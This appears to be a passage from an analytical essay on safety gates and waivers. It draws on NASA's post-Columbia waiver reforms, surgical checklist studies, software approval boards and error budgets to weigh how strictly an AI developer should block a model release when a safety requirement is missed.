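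### Why the Shuttle needed waivers

By 2003 NASA's list of critical items included 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them at the highest level of criticality. The newspaper Florida Today counted 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems at Columbia's launch, twice as many as at Challenger's, according to Space.com's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. The Shuttle hadn't necessarily become more dangerous, because NASA reviewed its critical items after Challenger, and a more thorough review could have found flaws that had always been there.

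Defenders of waivers can argue that a vehicle with thousands of critical parts could not have flown without them. A member of the Board told Time that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. This is a good argument against a gate that rejects every deviation, unless one thinks the Shuttle should not have flown at all. It is a weaker defence of how NASA granted and kept its waivers.

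A National Research Council committee audited NASA's review after Challenger. In its 1988 report, which the Board quotes, the committee called waiver decisions subjective, with few consistent criteria for approval or rejection. It also said the written justifications seemed to argue that the design was safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence that it wasn't.

Before Columbia, NASA also kept waivers on file after they were no longer needed. It cleared many of them after the accident, and Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that this had removed clutter and "out-of-date paperwork" and left waivers that kept managers' attention on real problems. Old waivers therefore did harm even when the flaws they covered were trivial, because a manager with more than a thousand on file can't give each one much thought. Airlines limit this build-up with repair deadlines, but many Shuttle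 waivers covered design features that mechanics couldn't repair.

### An independent authority over waivers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main objection was that the Shuttle programme ruled on its own requests for exceptions. NASA's safety staff relied on the programmes they oversaw for funding. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. In meetings, the other side almost always had more information than the safety staff and more capacity to analyse it.

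In 2002, a task force had proposed a partial remedy in which an independent safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, and NASA and its main contractor would hold the others. The Board considered this imperfect but agreed that safety staff needed the power to stop a launch.

The Board went further and recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". Board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick of FlightGlobal that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The programme could still ask for a waiver, but the people who granted it would not be responsible for the launch schedule.

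NASA gave the role to its chief engineer in 2005 and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials who report outside the programmes they oversee. Its earlier attempt at independent oversight is a reason for caution. After the Rogers Commission called for an independent safety office in 1986, NASA created one at headquarters. But government auditors found in 1990 that safety offices at its field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check, and the Board found the same problem in 2003.

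NASA also promised to comply with every recommendation the Board made for returning to flight. In comments published on SpaceRef, some reviewers of that effort said this may have been a mistake, because NASA made the promise before working out what the recommendations would involve or how the risks they addressed compared with others it was already tracking. Strict compliance with a safety list can take time and money away from addressing larger dangers that aren't on it.

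An AI developer could set up a similar independent authority, with its own budget and the power to refuse a waiver. It would also need its own testers. If Heron's release team skipped a hacking test, they could run it, so the authority wouldn't have to rely only on the team's evidence that the omission was harmless.

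## Surgical checklists and software approvals: measured effects of gates

NASA flew too few missions to measure how much a stricter gate would have helped. Surgeons operate on enough patients for researchers to compare deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduce a checklist. Some researchers have also compared patients whose surgical teams completed the checklist with those whose teams didn't. Software companies release new versions often enough for similar comparisons, but the best-known evidence about software comes from surveys.

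### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The original has 19 items, and the surgical team stops three times to confirm them aloud.

| Pause | When | Some of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity, consent and allergies; a working monitor for oxygen in the blood |
| Time out | Before the first incision | Everyone's name and role; the patient, operation and site again; antibiotics within the past hour, if needed |
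| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the operating room | The count of needles, sponges and instruments; the main concerns for recovery |

The items on a surgical checklist differ in importance. A team that skips the sponge count may leave a sponge inside the patient, but introductions matter little when the team has worked together all week.

The checklist's pauses give people in the room a chance to stop the operation, but none of the studies below tested a rule that an incomplete checklist must stop it. Surgeons went ahead with incomplete checklists, and researchers compared the results with those of operations where the checklist was complete. Better results with complete checklists are therefore not direct evidence for blocking operations when the checklist is incomplete.

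### The hospital that scored zero

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

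The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7% with the checklist, so more than four in ten still missed at least one.

| Hospital | Patients who received all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
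| 2 | 3.6%, 55.3% | 7.8%, 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8%, 51.0% | 13.5%, 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1%, 63.7% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4%, 18.1% | 10.1%, 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7%, 92.1% | 12.4%, 8.0% |
| 8 | 0%, 51.7% | 6.1%, 3.6% |

Complications fell most at hospital 5, followed by hospital 1, though the share of patients who received all six steps hardly changed at either. At hospital 5 that share stayed at zero because staff never documented an airway examination after the checklist was introduced, so a reviewer who counted only complete sets of steps would have seen no progress there. But the share of patients given antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

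This supports giving requirements different weights, though the evidence from one hospital is weak. Its complication rate started unusually high and might have fallen somewhat anyway. The six steps also cover only part of the checklist. The researchers couldn't measure how well teams conducted the new briefings, which may have helped at hospital 1.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. Staff who know they are in a study also often take more care. The researchers considered a general trend unlikely because the study lasted less than a year, and they found that having an observer in the room did not account for the improvement.

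### Nearly perfect compliance in Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 afterwards. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

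A modest benefit is still possible. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, and if the small observed difference were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the later procedures. But the study is hard to reconcile with a benefit on the scale of the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues recorded. Most of the Ontario patients went home the same day, so they had little risk to reduce, but deaths among patients who stayed in hospital did not fall significantly either.

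The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures. More than a third of the hospitals adopted a checklist in April 2010, the first month the published figures covered. This suggests that many were responding to the reporting requirement, though it doesn't show that they used the checklist badly.

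Observers elsewhere have found that surgical teams with a checklist often use it poorly. In *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist performance* (Singer, Molina and Li, 2016), trained observers rated how fully teams completed the list and how well they worked together. The teams used the list as intended in only 3% of cases. That figure can't be compared directly with Ontario's 98%, because it is a much stricter measure than whether a hospital used a checklist at all.

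Suppose a nurse asks whether the patient has had antibiotics, the anaesthetist nods while adjusting a drip, and the nurse ticks the box. The tick is evidence that the nurse asked, but the patient may have had the antibiotics three hours ago, or not at all. Nursing-home managers built their paper trails in much the same way.

Ontario also didn't require team training before hospitals began reporting. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original WHO study, the studies with large effects combined checklists with extensive team training or used a much longer list covering the patient's whole stay. The checklist may therefore work mainly by getting people to talk to each other, which requiring completed forms can't guarantee.

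### A randomised trial in Norway

Randomisation gives a better test of whether the checklist itself makes a difference. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. After three months without the checklist, five surgical specialties began using it a few weeks apart, in random order. The staggered starts let the researchers adjust for improvements that were happening anyway.

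The share of procedures with complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% after the surgical checklist was introduced. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 procedures in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The researchers excluded another 820 procedures from after the introduction, 613 with a partly completed checklist and 207 with none. This weakens the randomisation, because only the order in which specialties introduced the checklist was random, not whether teams completed it.

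With those procedures included, the complication rate is 12.4%, still a large improvement. The two figures imply that about 15% of the 820 procedures had complications. Patients with an incomplete checklist or none did worse than those with a complete one, but better than patients before the checklist was introduced. Partial use may have helped, or the specialties may have been improving for other reasons.

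The mix of patients also changed. Orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% of those compared, and they had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery. The main result held after statistical adjustment for this change. But the trial randomised only five specialties, and the researchers didn't calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, so the result is less certain than one would expect from thousands of procedures.

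### Complete and partial checklists

Two observational studies bear more directly on how to treat a deviation. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (van Klei, Hoff and colleagues, 2012) examined whether deaths among 25,513 adults at one Dutch hospital depended on how much of the checklist teams had completed. Teams completed all 22 items of the Dutch version for 4,353 of 11,151 patients (39%), and the median was 16 items.

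Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those with a completed checklist had 77% lower odds of dying. The odds were 16% higher with a partially completed checklist, a difference that could be due to chance, and 57% higher with no checklist. At first glance, this strongly supports strict compliance, because partial completion seems to have had no benefit.

Patients were 57% more likely to die when the checklist went unused, more plausibly because teams skipped it for patients already in danger than because skipping it was that harmful. Someone bleeding heavily after a car crash needs surgery before anyone has time to read out 22 items. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the higher death rate. It would also make completed checklists look more effective than they are, because teams have more time to finish them during calmer operations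 on healthier patients.

*Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2016) addressed part of this problem. The study followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals after the health service had made the checklist compulsory, and adjusted for age, sex, type of surgery, whether the surgery was an emergency, and each patient's predicted risk score.

| Parts completed | Patients | Complications | Odds of complications compared with no parts, after adjustment |
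|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 16.9% | |
| One | 270 | 15.2% | 2% lower |
| Two | 2,052 | 13.6% | 17% lower |
| Three | 4,172 | 9.7% | 43% lower |

Only the 43% reduction was statistically significant, partly because so few patients had no checklist. The estimate for two parts of the checklist is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to a 26% increase, so two parts may still have helped.

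Comparing cases with three completed parts to cases with two avoids the small group. The adjusted figures imply that the odds of a complication were about 31% lower when the team completed the third part. In 93% of the cases with two completed parts, the missing part was the sign-out, which takes place after the surgeon has finished. A sign-out therefore can't prevent a slip during the operation, but it can catch a missing sponge or warn the recovery staff of a problem.

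Bad operations could also cause incomplete checklists, rather than the reverse, because a team is more likely to skip the sign-out when an operation has gone badly and everyone is in a hurry. Adjusting for the patient's condition before surgery doesn't remove this effect. Mayer and colleagues also suggest that the sign-out suffers because the anaesthetist wants to move the patient to recovery while the nurses prepare for the next case. They couldn't tell how far a complete checklist was simply a sign of a team that already took safety seriously.

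The study estimated that complications would have been 14% lower if every team had completed all three parts of the checklist, but it described this figure as crude and likely to overstate the real benefit. Completing the checklist did not seem to prevent complications in low-risk patients. The study also did not find fewer deaths when the checklist was completed, although with only 59 deaths it could easily have missed a difference.

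Selection can also affect comparisons between whole hospitals. Medical News Today reports that in South Carolina, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a checklist programme and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at 44 other hospitals. Hospitals that complete a long programme may well be better managed in other ways. A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, found that many studies of the checklist had an unclear or high risk of bias, often because of how they handled randomisation and blinding.

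None of this research measures the effect of a small deviation. In the Dutch study, a partially completed checklist could have anywhere from one to 21 of its 22 items filled in, and Mayer and colleagues compared whole parts of the checklist. Neither study compared 21 completed items with 22, which is closer to the situation at a release gate when a developer has met 59 of 60 requirements. The effect of missing one requirement probably depends on which one it is.

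### Approval boards for software

Many companies require a board from outside the development team to approve each software change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme now at Google, has surveyed people who work in software about how their organisations release it and how often releases cause trouble. In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on these surveys, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that organisations that required outside approval released less often, took longer to deliver each change and recovered more slowly from failures. They found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that failed.

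That is evidence against the belief that an approval board reliably makes up for its delays by reducing failures. But a survey correlation can't show what would happen if a particular company abolished its board. A bank running forty-year-old software may have a board because its changes are dangerous, and it would probably release slowly even without one.

The same problem could hide a real benefit. Suppose that without boards, 20% of changes would fail at companies with fragile systems and 10% at other companies. If only the fragile companies set up boards, and the boards halve their failure rate, both groups end up at 10%. A survey would then find no correlation between boards and failures.

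Survey answers are also impressions, and the same person often describes both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated by the approval board may be harsh about both. Failure rates also give a five-minute fault the same weight as a week-long outage, so a board that prevented only rare disasters might barely change them.

Forsgren, Humble and Kim objected mainly to approval by people far from the work. They preferred review by colleagues who know the code, combined with automated tests that reject bad changes. An automated test can be a very strict gate, since it blocks a failing change however important the customer is.

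This is a reason to be cautious about the independent waiver authority proposed after the Columbia accident, at least if its members only read summaries and hold meetings instead of running tests. But the surveys mostly cover ordinary software, where the team that causes a failure usually has to fix it. That is rarely true of severe harm from AI, so the surveys are weaker evidence for leaving approval to an AI developer's own team.

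### Spending an allowance of failure

Google's engineers described another kind of tolerance in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A company first sets a reliability target for a service. If the target is 99.9% over 30 days, the service may be down for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes. This allowance is the error budget. The team may release new features while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes and works on reliability.

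Suppose one faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes and another for 20. The team has exceeded its error budget by about two minutes and has to stop releasing, even if both releases passed every review. A team that skipped a review without causing an outage has used none of its budget. An error budget therefore allows bad outcomes up to a limit and doesn't count deviations from procedure, whereas a materiality threshold at a release gate allows some deviations before anyone knows the outcome.

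Developers want to ship features and operations staff want to avoid outages. Agreeing on the budget in advance also saves them from arguing before each release, since both can see how many minutes remain.

Judging teams by their outage records rewards luck over a few releases but much less over many. A careless team that causes an outage in 5% of its releases has a 77% chance of getting through five releases without one (0.95^5), but less than a 1% chance of getting through a hundred. A company that ships every day would therefore soon find out which teams are careless, while an AI developer that releases five major models a year usually wouldn't.

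Error budgets also assume that the company can undo a failure. Engineers can restore the previous version of a service within minutes, and most users will forgive a short outage. If Heron helps someone build a biological weapon, the developer can't make up for the harm by pausing new features. The developer could sensibly set an error budget for Heron's outages or for harmless requests that Heron wrongly refuses, but it has to judge the risk of severe harms before release.

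### Measuring a gate with few releases

AI developers release too few models for anyone to test a release gate the way researchers tested the surgical checklist. Mayer and colleagues calculated that they would need 2,809 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 11% to 7%. Twelve developers each releasing ten models a year would take more than 23 years to reach that number of releases, even if one release in nine caused harm that researchers could count. If harm followed one release in 1,000 and a gate halved that rate, a 90% chance of detecting the effect would require about 126,000 releases, split into two equal groups.

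Developers could measure intermediate steps instead, as Haynes and colleagues did with antibiotics. That worked because earlier research had shown that giving antibiotics at the right time reduces wound infections by 33% to 88%. AI developers don't appear to have comparable evidence for most of the requirements in their frameworks. With it, they could say more confidently which omissions should block a release.

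Incomplete files could still be a useful warning, as small accounting errors are. In the English hospitals, patients with incomplete checklists had more complications, which could help someone decide where to look even if completing the checklist would not have helped.

A release gate can assess deviations only if staff record gaps honestly. In England, 38% of patients had at least one part of the surgical checklist missing, so researchers could compare them with the rest. By 2013, nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, and such figures don't show which operations need attention. A strict gate would give staff an even stronger reason to tick every box, so the AI developer would need someone to check that the steps were done, for example by rerunning a sample of the tests.

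A developer can also measure how well its reviewers judge deviations without waiting for a disaster. It could give them 30 realistic release files, each with a planted deviation that testers know would hide a dangerous ability, mixed with files whose deviations are harmless. If the reviewers approved six of the 30 dangerous files, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 39%. In the earlier calculation, with 5% of deviations dangerous, that range would put the threshold at which strictness becomes the better rule between 50 and 240 times as much harm from a dangerous release as from a delay.

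That range is wide, but it is based on a measurement, while the earlier calculation used a guess. The developer could also use the exercise to measure how often reviewers block harmless deviations. The true miss rate for unfamiliar dangers is probably higher, because reviewers may be more careful if they know some files are tests, and the developer can plant only dangers it already understands.
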